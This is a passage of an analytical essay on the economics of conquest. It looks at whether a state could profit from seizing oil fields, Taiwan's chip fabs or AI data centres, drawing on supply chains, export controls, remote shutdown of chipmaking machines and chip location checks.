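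The evidence supports a narrower version of Liberman's claim. An occupier that is willing to use force and keeps factories supplied can extract a large share of an industrial country's output for several years. Modern nationalism does not guarantee resistance, so a planner has to estimate how likely it is. The evidence for profit over decades is weaker because it comes largely from Japan's empire, which ended in total defeat.

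Many of these conquerors were defeated, partly because of their conquests. Liberman himself lists the reactions in a passage that Times Higher Education reprints: Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia led to war with the United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe produced NATO and an expensive arms race. French payments were worth a great deal to Germany in 1943, but far less than the resources of the coalition that its conquests had brought together.

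### The opportunity cost of an army

Liberman's accounts begin with the occupier already in place. In *Crude Calculations*, Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz (2021) include the cost of invading and ask how it changes as the attacking country becomes more productive. They look at the conqueror's economy, which determines the opportunity cost of a war, whereas most earlier work had looked at the victim's.

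In simplified form, conquest is profitable if

**B > N × w**

where *B* is the benefit from the captured asset, *N* is the number of units of labour and equipment that the conquest uses up or ties down, and *w* is what each unit would otherwise have produced. Higher productivity raises *w*, so each soldier costs the economy more. It also lowers *N*, since a more productive country can give each soldier better weapons and transport and therefore needs fewer of them. The total cost falls only if *N* falls by a larger factor than *w* rises.

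In a hypothetical example, two countries want the same oil field, worth $3 billion. In the poorer country, a worker produces $5,000 a year, and conquering the field would occupy 200,000 soldiers for a year, at an opportunity cost of $1 billion. In the richer country, a worker produces $50,000 a year. If better equipment let it conquer the field with 100,000 soldiers, the cost would be $5 billion. It would need to use fewer than 20,000 soldiers to conquer the field more cheaply than the poorer country. The field is therefore a profitable target only for the poorer country, even though the richer one has the better army.

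Oil is a good test because it suits a conqueror unusually well. The wells can't move, a small workforce can run them, and their output sells on a world market. If a rich state would lose money by seizing oil fields, it would probably also lose money by seizing assets that need more cooperation.

Coe and Markowitz estimated the costs and benefits of conquering oil in the Persian Gulf for the United States in 2003 and for Iraq in 1990. They found that conquest would have cost the United States more than the oil was worth to it, whereas for Iraq the benefits exceeded the costs.

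The wider the gap between estimated costs and benefits, the larger the error needed to reverse such a finding. If an estimate put the costs at twice the benefits, the loss would become a profit only if the true benefit were more than double the estimate, or the true cost less than half. If an estimate put the benefits a third above the costs, reducing the benefit by a quarter would eliminate the profit.

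No accounts record the totals, so the calculation relies on bounds. A bound gives strong support when it is biased against the conclusion. To show that the United States had a net loss, an analyst should use a high estimate of the oil's value and a low estimate of the war's cost. More realistic estimates would then only increase the loss. To show that Iraq made a net profit, the analyst should use a low estimate for the oil and a high one for the war. Lost production is a low measure of a war's cost because it values a soldier's life only at what the soldier would have earned.

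The estimates also depend on assumptions about what a conqueror does after seizing the oil. A state profits only if it keeps the income left after paying for extraction. The United States did not keep Iraq's oil income after invading in 2003, so the American estimate describes a policy of taking the oil rather than the actual war. A conqueror that pumps much more oil also lowers the price of every barrel it sells, including those from its own fields.

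The most important assumption in the Iraqi case is that the conquest lasts. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in August 1990. Within a week the United Nations had banned Iraq's oil exports, and by the end of February 1991 an American-led coalition had driven it out. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq then paid $52.4 billion in compensation, in instalments that ended in 2022. The favourable estimate is therefore of what Iraq stood to gain if other states had let it stay, and most of the profits Liberman describes depend on the same condition.

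The contrast between the two countries fits the idea that wealth makes conquest less profitable, but it can't separate the effect of wealth from other differences between them. Iraq bordered Kuwait and had a huge army left over from its war with Iran, with few civilian jobs for its soldiers to return to. The United States had to move its forces halfway round the world, which would have raised its costs even if its workers had been no more productive than Iraq's.

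### How automation changes the calculation

AI could affect both *N* and *w*. Drones and other automated weapons might replace many soldiers, and automated surveillance might shrink the garrison needed for an occupation. But AI that makes an economy richer also raises the value of whatever a war interrupts. The chips that control a fleet of drones have an opportunity cost too, since they could otherwise earn revenue.

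Automation makes conquest cheaper only if the saving in numbers outweighs the rise in the value of each unit. If AI doubles what a unit of labour or equipment produces in civilian use, the attacker must need less than half as many units for the cost to fall. Even then, the costs of conquest can exceed the benefits. If taking an oil field initially costs twice as much as it brings in, a doubling of productivity would raise the costs to four times the benefits if nothing else changed. The attacker would then gain only if the force it needed shrank to less than a quarter of its original size.

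Unlike oil, compute becomes more valuable to its captor as AI improves. If the value of the captured compute doubles along with productivity, the two increases cancel out, and the force needs to shrink only to less than half. The attacker then gains only if it captures more usable capacity than it uses. Suppose that an attack ties up resources worth 30 units of output for one year, and that the captured chips yield 10 units a year for two years. The attacker loses 10 units, and doubling the value of every unit doubles the loss. If automation cut the resources needed to 15 units, the attacker would gain 5 units.

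Automation may or may not reduce the force an attacker needs, because the defender can automate too. Both sides in Ukraine used enormous numbers of cheap drones in 2024 and 2025, and the front moved slowly, partly because drones made advancing in the open so dangerous. How many soldiers and machines an attacker needs depends on its advantage over the defender, not on how advanced its weapons are in absolute terms. Two countries that automate at the same pace may find conquest no easier than before, while both have more to lose by fighting.

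Conquest would be most attractive to a state with a highly automated army and a poor civilian economy. A government could reach this combination by buying drones abroad or by directing its best engineers into weapons. Like Iraq in 1990, it would give up little by going to war, and it would need fewer soldiers than Iraq did. But it would also have fewer firms and engineers able to use captured chips than a richer state, so it could probably use only a small share of what it seized.

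## Trade: whether captured plant can be supplied and kept running

Germany could have kept more French factories running by sending them coal. An occupier of Taiwan could not supply the island's chip factories so easily, because much of what they need comes from a handful of companies in Europe, Japan and the United States. The occupier's gain would therefore depend on whether those companies kept trading with it.

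### Angell on capturing trade

Angell thought that a military victory could not transfer trade. In *Foreign Trade and Military Power*, a chapter of *The Great Illusion*, he answered writers who expected Germany to take over Britain's markets if it won control of the sea. He argued that commerce is the exchange of one product for another, so a merchant in Argentina buys the better or cheaper cutlery regardless of the seller's naval power. His examples included Switzerland, which had no battleships but was winning orders in Canada, and Norway, whose shipping trade was nearly three times Britain's relative to population.

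A victorious Germany would also have had to make the goods that Britain exported. Those exports depended on mines, well-equipped workshops and people with years of training, and Germany could not have matched them immediately after winning a naval battle. If it had kept British goods from their buyers, Britain would have had less to spend on German ones, because a country pays for its imports by selling exports.

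This argument works well against a navy that cuts off a rival's shipping, but less well against an army that captures the workshops with the workers inside. Angell also assumed that buyers can choose between sellers. Argentina could buy cutlery from several countries, whereas Nvidia depends on TSMC for its best chips. If a captor could keep TSMC's plants running, it would control a supply of chips that buyers could not easily replace.

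### Brooks's four changes in production

Brooks argued that four changes since the Second World War have made the most advanced countries less profitable to conquer, even if the invader holds the factories and nobody resists.

Companies now make each part of a product wherever it suits them best. A conqueror who took a country with a car industry used to get nearly everything needed to build a car. Today he might get a transmission factory, while the engines come from a second country and the body panels from a third. He would have to pay to build plants for the missing parts, convert existing plants or buy the parts abroad. He could instead sell the transmissions to the foreign carmaker, but it would look for a safer supplier and stop investing in the captured factory, which would soon be out of date.

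Companies have also formed many more alliances to develop technology, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did for a new chip in 1992. A conqueror captures only one partner's share of the work. If his own country's companies belong to the alliance, the attack damages their research too.

Advanced economies depend more on knowledge than they used to. Machines that an invader carries home are worth less without the people who know how to run them, and the most skilled people are often the most able to leave. Investors avoid risky projects in occupied territory because the invader can't credibly promise to leave them the profits. The occupier also has to check that people are working, but a supervisor can't easily tell whether an engineer is stalling or solving a difficult problem, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

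Foreign investment reduces both the desire to conquer and the return from conquest. By 1989, American parent companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, so the United States already had much of what it could have won by invading. China has far less foreign ownership to substitute for conquest in the chip industry. In 2015, the state-backed company Tsinghua Unigroup offered $23 billion for the American memory maker Micron and sought stakes in Taiwanese firms that package chips, but the deals failed amid political opposition.

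Brooks reasoned mainly from how companies behave, because he had almost no cases to test. The only fairly modern economies conquered since 1945 were in Eastern Europe, and they lagged far behind the West. He expected the benefits of conquest to shrink but not disappear. He also noted that a conqueror who captures an important stage of production can charge high prices until customers find another source. Taiwan's chip industry fits this exception better than almost any other.

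### What a captured fab would need

A fab builds circuits on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, one layer at a time. Lithography machines use light to project each layer's pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a failure at almost any step can ruin it.

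*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces who supplies TSMC. The table combines its list with some other essential inputs. No army has captured a working fab, so the last column gives inferences from how fabs work.

| Input | Main source | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Taiwan, mostly from imported fuel | Production stops at once |
| Parts and servicing for EUV machines | ASML, with German optics and light sources | Machines fail one after another over weeks or months |
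| Light-sensitive coatings and other special chemicals | Mainly Japan | Production stops when stocks run out, probably within months |
| Process engineers | TSMC's own staff | More chips fail within days or weeks |
| Chip design software | Mostly American companies | Existing designs continue, but new ones become difficult |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea | The fab still makes processors, but nobody can finish most AI chips |

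China could restore the electricity on its own. It could also keep making chips from designs already in the fab, because the fab would have the masks, the plates that carry each design's patterns. The servicing and chemicals are much harder to replace. EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* finds that nine countries dominate the trade in chips, materials and equipment, and all depend on one another.

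Accidents and sanctions give some idea of how soon a fab stops without outside support and how long it takes to restart. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Texas in February 2021, the plant took more than a month to return to normal, even with willing staff and suppliers. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker accused of using Micron's secrets (a US court acquitted it in 2024), lost its American suppliers in October 2018. Their engineers left within days, and by January the company was preparing to halt production in March. But Yangtze Memory, a larger Chinese company, kept its fab running after it lost its American service engineers in October 2022. It had an experienced workforce and Chinese suppliers that were learning to replace some of the American ones. A captured fab would keep running longest if the captor had also prepared experienced staff and replacement suppliers.

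TSMC's engineers would be both essential and hard to coerce. A fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, depends on people who find the causes of tiny defects, and an engineer could deliberately overlook a cause without looking like a saboteur. The kind of threats that made French factory workers turn up for work could therefore keep a fab staffed but still leave it producing unusable chips.

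A captor would have to leave the machines where they are and run the fabs in Taiwan, within range of any missiles its enemies still had. Each of ASML's most advanced EUV machines weighs 180 tons, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that ASML told US officials only its own staff can move them.

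### Disabling or destroying the fabs

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing anonymous sources, that ASML and TSMC can disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invades Taiwan, and that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could do this remotely (Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024)). A fuller version of the report, in the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, adds that the Netherlands had run simulations. The many later accounts of a "kill switch" seem to be based on this one report.

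ASML has been more open about its monitoring. In 2026 it gave officials in Washington a document stating that 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide, none in China, and that ASML could automatically detect any loss of connection. Jacobs describes the document in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* and adds that the machines need constant maintenance from ASML's engineers.

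A remote shutdown command needs a working connection. China would probably cut Taiwan's undersea cables at the start of an invasion, according to a Bloomberg Economics study that Insurance Journal republished. That might stop the command from arriving, unless ASML had sent it earlier or had designed the machines to shut down when they lose contact. But cutting the cables would also end remote diagnosis, and the machines would still run short of parts, so a remote shutdown would bring forward a stoppage that was likely anyway.

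Others have proposed destroying the fabs. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants so that an invader would gain nothing from them. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States would not let the fabs fall into Chinese hands. Taiwanese officials disliked the idea. In 2022 intelligence chief Chen Ming-tong called it unnecessary because TSMC could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's.

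If Chen was right, blowing up the fabs would add little to deterrence and would leave Taiwan without its main industry after the war. The threat to destroy them makes more sense as insurance against a later deal in which the suppliers return.

### Whether the suppliers would stay away

China could offer to keep selling Taiwan's most advanced chips if ASML and the Japanese chemical companies kept supplying the captured fabs. Such a deal is possible because refusing it would hurt the suppliers' own countries. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, by Bloomberg Economics' count. Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, argues that controlling Taiwan's chip industry would give China unprecedented leverage over the world economy, and that other governments would have to weigh their economies against the risk of a wider war.

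Western countries have been only partly united in restricting China's access to chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. But Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in their fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to end both sales and servicing. The Dutch government opposes it, partly because ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales. Dutch chip companies rely heavily on sales to both Taiwan and China, according to HCSS's *The cost of conflict* (2024).

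An invasion would change the politics, as Russia's did in 2022, and it seems likely that most suppliers would refuse to serve the fabs while the fighting lasted. Bloomberg Economics thinks the United States might extend its export controls to Taiwan even after a peaceful unification. It is harder to predict whether an embargo would still hold several years later. If Western countries had built enough fabs of their own by then, they could maintain it. If not, their need for chips might gradually weaken it, and the usable share of the captured plant would rise from close to zero to a substantial level.

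### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Even if its suppliers came back, the captor would have suffered large economic losses from the war. The Bloomberg Economics study estimates how far output would fall in the first year of a war between China and the United States, and in a year-long blockade.

| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
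| World | −9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) | −5.3% |

The model adds up the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that industries that use chips shrink in line with the chip supply, so stockpiles would make the real loss smaller. It also assumes that neither power strikes the other's homeland. Such strikes would make the loss much larger. The figure for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. USIP's *Costly Conflict* reports an earlier Bloomberg estimate that put China's loss at 16.7%, so the 11% figure is sensitive to the method.

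Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity a year at risk. This includes $1.6 trillion in revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing. The eventual fall in GDP could be smaller or larger than the total at risk. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports a 2022 estimate by the US Semiconductor Industry Association that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%. That is over three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade.

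Sanctions would add to the damage from the war. The Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group estimate that full G7 sanctions on China would cost the world $3 trillion, Magnier reports in the South China Morning Post. But CSIS's *Scared Strait* concludes that "the conflict is the sanction," meaning that China would suffer severely whether or not other countries united against it. Most of the damage in the financial crisis of 1914 also came from the war itself.

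China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion, so a loss of 11% is about $2.2 trillion in one year. TSMC's sales in 2025 were about $120 billion. If China captured the company undamaged, collected all of its revenue and paid nothing to run it, China would need about eighteen years to recover that year's loss. Even a large error in either figure would not make the fabs a good reason to start a war.

However, a government might invade for other reasons, and it would then suffer most of this loss whether or not it wanted the fabs. Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, which introduces a set of studies on what China would lose in a failed attack, warns that leaders often accept heavy losses for political ends. Xi Jinping might attack despite expecting heavy casualties if he thought Taiwan was about to separate permanently.

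### Pham and Scholten's evidence on supply chains

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten generalize from fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers to a theory of deterrence. They argue that deterrence depends more on what countries trade than on how much. An invader can capture an oil field and pump the oil, but it can't capture the parts, tools and materials that a complex product needs from other countries. Trade in complex products should therefore deter war better than trade in oil or wheat.

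Pham and Scholten think TSMC's whole network of suppliers helps protect Taiwan from invasion. The common "silicon shield" theory credits the importance of Taiwan's chip industry, but they think that importance would be a reason to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips with only Taiwanese inputs. They compare the supplier network to a testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

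They tested the theory on international crises with qualitative comparative analysis, a method halfway between case studies and statistics. It works as follows:

1. The researchers code each crisis for whether certain conditions were present, such as heavy trade in goods with foreign inputs.
2. They group the crises that share the same combination of conditions.
3. They check how consistently each combination goes with the outcome, here whether the crisis escalated. If eight of ten crises with the same combination stayed peaceful, for example, its consistency would be 80%.

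The results suggest that complex supply chains reduce the risk of war overall, and that bringing production home can increase it. A case study of chips and relations between Taiwan, China and the United States illustrates the mechanism.

The method shows which combinations of conditions go with peace, but not how much each contributes. The study covers only crises, so it leaves out countries whose trade ties prevented one. Supply chains as intricate as those for chips are also too recent to have played a part in many crises. A link between such trade and restraint could arise because governments couldn't use what they captured, or because they would lose the trade, as older theories also predict. Only the first explanation is directly relevant to what a captured fab is worth, and the engineering evidence supports it better than the history of crises does.

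### When trade gives a reason to fight

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade can also cause wars. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he holds that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may attack to secure them. In simplified form:

**Expected value of trade = p × G − (1 − p) × L**

Here *p* is the chance that trade continues, *G* is the gain if it does, and *L* is the harm of being cut off after coming to depend on it.

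Suppose, with invented numbers, that *G* is 100 and *L* is 60. If leaders think trade is 90% likely to continue, peace is worth 84 to them. If they think it is only 30% likely, peace is worth −12. A war to seize oil wells with a net value of −10 would then be slightly better than peace in the second case, even though it makes a loss.

Japan in 1941 is Copeland's best-known example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. Japan went to war in December and soon seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. It got many of the wells working again, but American submarines sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

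Fabs change the calculation because the captor would still lack the inputs needed to run them. If a war for fabs left the country at −40 instead of −10, peace would be the better choice unless leaders thought trade was less than 12.5% likely to continue. Copeland's theory and Pham and Scholten's are compatible, because fear of being cut off creates a motive for war, while the supply chain determines whether conquest would relieve the shortage.

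Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that extensive trade is not enough to prevent a war. Russia sold most of its exported gas to Europe and attacked anyway. Pham and Scholten note that it later redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. They add that Ukraine had traditional resources, such as farmland, oil and gas, which an army can seize by taking territory.

#### Export controls as a motive

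Export controls put China closer to Japan's position. A country that can't buy advanced chips has less trade to lose by fighting and more to gain from any chips it captures. Pham and Scholten argue that broad American controls are pushing China to replace foreign suppliers, which reduces the dependence that restrains it. They recommend narrow controls with clear conditions for lifting them.

However, controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment probably affect the value of a seizure differently. Withholding chips makes captured chips more valuable, whereas withholding EUV machines and the skills to maintain them keeps captured fabs useless for longer. Withholding the machines also gives China a reason to develop its own. Pham and Scholten accept that someone who expected a war soon would favour strict controls, because delaying China would matter more than keeping it dependent on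 foreign suppliers.

No one knows whether controls have made an invasion more likely. If Hsiao is right that Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, the effect is probably small.

### Buying, renting and smuggling

A country short of chips has cheaper ways to get them than war. The United States relaxed its export rules in January 2026 and later cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to Pham and Scholten. Nvidia gives a quarter of the proceeds to the US government. At the end of 2025 an H200 cost Chinese buyers roughly $27,000, so a million would cost about $27 billion. The $2.2 trillion that China might lose in the first year of a war would buy about 80 million at that price, far more than Nvidia could supply.

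Smuggled chips cost more than those bought officially, but still far less than a war. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so at twice the official H200 price, these would have cost $36 billion, less than 2% of the estimated loss from a war.

Renting suits a company that needs computing power but doesn't need to own the chips. In 2025, cloud companies commonly charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H100. At $4, renting 100,000 of them all year costs $3.5 billion.

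China's access to computing power is therefore limited more by permission than by money. Washington can withdraw export licences, and its new rule on foreign data centres may limit renting. Smugglers can be caught, and smuggled chips come without the maker's support. But a war would close these channels much more completely than any current rule does. Chinese companies would probably lose most of the computing power they rent abroad within days, and a seizure would have to make up for that loss before it gave China a net gain.

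### How self-sufficiency would change the result

China is trying to make its own chips and the machines that produce them. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports that Chinese companies plan to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, citing The Information. That is less than a tenth of the number of ASML machines thought to be running in China. Chinese engineers use the older DUV machines to make advanced chips by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that a working Chinese EUV machine will not arrive before 2030.

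Progress of this kind could raise or lower the value of Taiwan's fabs to China. China could supply more of what a captured fab needs, which would raise the usable share, but it would also make more chips at home and so need the fab less. These effects need not cancel out, because a fab stops if it lacks any one essential input. Replacing half of the foreign inputs might add almost nothing to the usable share, while replacing the last one could add a great deal.

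Capture would be most useful while China could maintain EUV machines but not yet build many. Making spare parts for an existing machine is easier than making a whole one, so China might reach that point some years before it had enough advanced fabs of its own. During those years, Taiwan's installed machines, if they survived the fighting, would give China advanced capacity sooner than it could build it. Once China could build EUV machines in quantity, it could expand production at home without the risk of a seizure.

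Self-sufficiency would also reduce China's losses from a war, whatever happened to the fabs, because a country that makes its own chips and chipmaking equipment loses less when others stop trading with it. A more self-sufficient China might therefore have less reason to want TSMC but also less reason to fear the consequences of invading Taiwan.

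## What a captured data centre would deliver

A data centre needs much less from abroad than a fab does. It uses no special chemicals, and its installed chips can keep running for years with electricity, cooling, ordinary software and some spare parts. A captor could therefore hope to use a larger share of a seized data centre's capacity than of TSMC's plants.

This section uses the example of a large AI campus that draws one gigawatt, enough electricity for a city. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so a gigawatt would run roughly 480,000 of them.

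### What the site needs

The table lists what the campus depends on and what its owner could do before an army arrived. The last column is inferred from how such sites work, because no owner is known to have faced that choice.

| Need | Purpose | What the owner can do first |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Runs everything, and backup generators cover only short gaps | Wreck the transformers or cut the supply lines |
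| Cooling | Carries heat away from chips that would otherwise shut down almost at once | Drain or contaminate the coolant |
| Internal network | Lets thousands of chips work on one job | Erase the settings and cut the cables |
| Software | Starts the servers and divides up the work | Wipe the drives and lock the servers |
| Spare parts | Replace failed chips, pumps and power supplies | Remove the stock and ask makers to stop deliveries |
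| Staff | Repair the equipment and run the software | Evacuate them |

Wiping the drives is the quickest of these steps. Operators usually encrypt them, so deleting the keys makes the contents unreadable within seconds. That protects customers' data and any model weights on the site, but it leaves the chips unharmed. The captor could then install a free operating system and AI software, which its engineers probably already know.

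Electricity and cooling are harder to replace. According to Vogt and Kollars's Modern War Institute article, a rack, or cabinet, of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, and some large data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. The power station, the gas pipeline and the water source may all be in territory the defender still holds.

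Russia has had this problem at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which its troops captured in March 2022. The plant's six reactors can produce about 5.7 gigawatts and used to supply about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. They kept supplying the Ukrainian grid until the last one stopped in September 2022, and the plant then delivered power to neither Ukraine nor Russia for at least three years. Fighting repeatedly cut the lines that bring in electricity for its safety systems. Its staff fell from about 12,000 to about 4,500 by early 2024. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 emptied the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water.

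A captured data centre would be easier to restart than a reactor, because a mistake there can't release radiation, so the captor could accept more risk. But AI chips lose much of their value in three years, while a reactor left idle for that long can still have decades of use left.

An owner with an hour's warning would have to choose what to wreck. Blowing up the main transformers could shut the site down for a long time, since large replacements often take two to four years to arrive. But the captor could still carry off the chips unless the owner damaged about 6,700 racks of 72 chips each.

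### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks in 2026 are the best evidence of how long a damaged site can stay out of use. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region. Each zone is a group of one or more data centres, and customers spread their data across several zones in case one fails.

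According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that water from the fire-fighting systems did further damage in some places. An owner could presumably use the same systems to ruin the equipment before leaving.

The outage grew longer and more serious over the next six months:

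- In April, the loss of a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline.
- On 30 April, Amazon said repairs in both countries would take several months. It had stopped billing customers there, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).
- On 15 September, it said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

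After the first strike in Bahrain, Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did so before the region failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. An owner who sees an invasion coming could also move data and software out, though not the chips.

Investors became more cautious about the Gulf but did not abandon it. The UAE began considering underground and blast-resistant buildings for a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. OpenAI, which was to take a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The strikes can't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI had announced its part in the project ten months before they began. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that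 Amazon had committed $220 billion to infrastructure worldwide for 2026.

Insurance prices rose more sharply. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, reaching $5 million for every $100 million insured. The paper's financial model ranks the UAE as the most profitable of ten countries for data centres in peacetime. In the model, a prolonged war would move it to sixth, with returns about 8% below those in the United States.

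Iran only denied Amazon the use of these sites and gained no computing power, but a state that captured a data centre would be exposed to the same kind of attack, because it would hold a large, fixed target whose exact location its enemies know. At the Gulf rate of 5%, insuring a $50 billion campus would cost $2.5 billion. A captor could hardly buy such cover, and its enemy would probably have better weapons than Iran's drones.

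### Locks and location checks

An owner who could disable the chips remotely would not need to bomb them. This has worked with farm machinery. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because someone had locked them remotely. The machines still had some value as spare parts.

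Nvidia's chips had no such lock in late 2026, according to the company. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers could find and use any hidden control and a flaw built into the hardware would be permanent. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious weaknesses. A kill switch would also be a military risk, since an enemy who learned how to operate it could shut down a country's AI without firing a missile.

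Nvidia offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server that reports the chips' location, temperature, errors and power use. Nvidia says the program can read this information but can't change how a chip runs. According to TechSpot, the company could see chips in a forbidden country but has no technical means of turning them off. Nvidia's instructions describe the program as ordinary software on the server, so a captor could presumably remove it by wiping the machine.

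The service covered just over 100,000 chips in November 2026, about as many as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was running a year earlier. That number should rise, because Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the service (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The newest chips can also prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with their built-in software, but the H100's generation can't yet do this through the service, according to Converge Digest.

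#### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require location checks on exported chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. A June version of the text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to detect whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

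In one of the methods it lists, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays along the route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone copies its secret key to another machine.

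This would do little to stop a captor. The owner of a seized campus already knows where it is, and chips that the captor disconnects would just fail the check. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also leaves out chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Location checks would be more useful if the captor moved the chips, because they might reveal where the chips had gone if the captor ever connected them to the internet.

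The text tells the department to study ways of preventing unauthorised use and allows it to require stronger mechanisms later. For example, chips could need a new electronic licence every few weeks. A captured data centre would then stop working when its licences ran out, even if the captor had cut its network cables. But such a rule would apply to future exports, so it would take years to reach most of the chips in use.

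Until then, the most useful locks are the ones operators put on their own servers. Large cloud companies build servers that start only with software carrying the company's digital signature. The captor could move Nvidia's chips into other servers, but that takes time and suitable parts. Google's chips would be harder to reuse, because they depend heavily on equipment and software that Google designed for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so this difficulty would affect a large part of what a state could seize.

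### Wear and spare parts

Chips in a large cluster fail often. In 2024 Meta described a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s that stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 220 of these stops. If each of those 220 had meant the loss of one chip, the cluster would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since a restart or a repair clears many faults.

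A captor with no new supplies could take parts from some servers to repair others, as Russian airlines did with the foreign-leased aircraft they kept in 2022. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts that March, but Reuters found from customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russia between May 2022 and June 2023, mostly through other countries. Russian airlines carried 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024.

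These totals include planes the airlines owned, so they don't measure the usable share of the leased ones. Still, traffic could hardly have recovered if most of the leased fleet had stopped flying. The case suggests that a high share could stay usable for several years after the makers withdraw, but Russia had two advantages that an invading army would lack. The planes were already in Russia, and the pilots and mechanics who knew them were willing to keep working.

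Russia also ended up paying for many of the aircraft. In 2023 a Russian state insurer paid AerCap about $645 million for 17 planes and some spare engines. A working airliner may be worth that price, because it can fly for 25 years. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, so a state that seized them could still face the owner's claim after the chips had stopped being useful.

### How fast chips lose value

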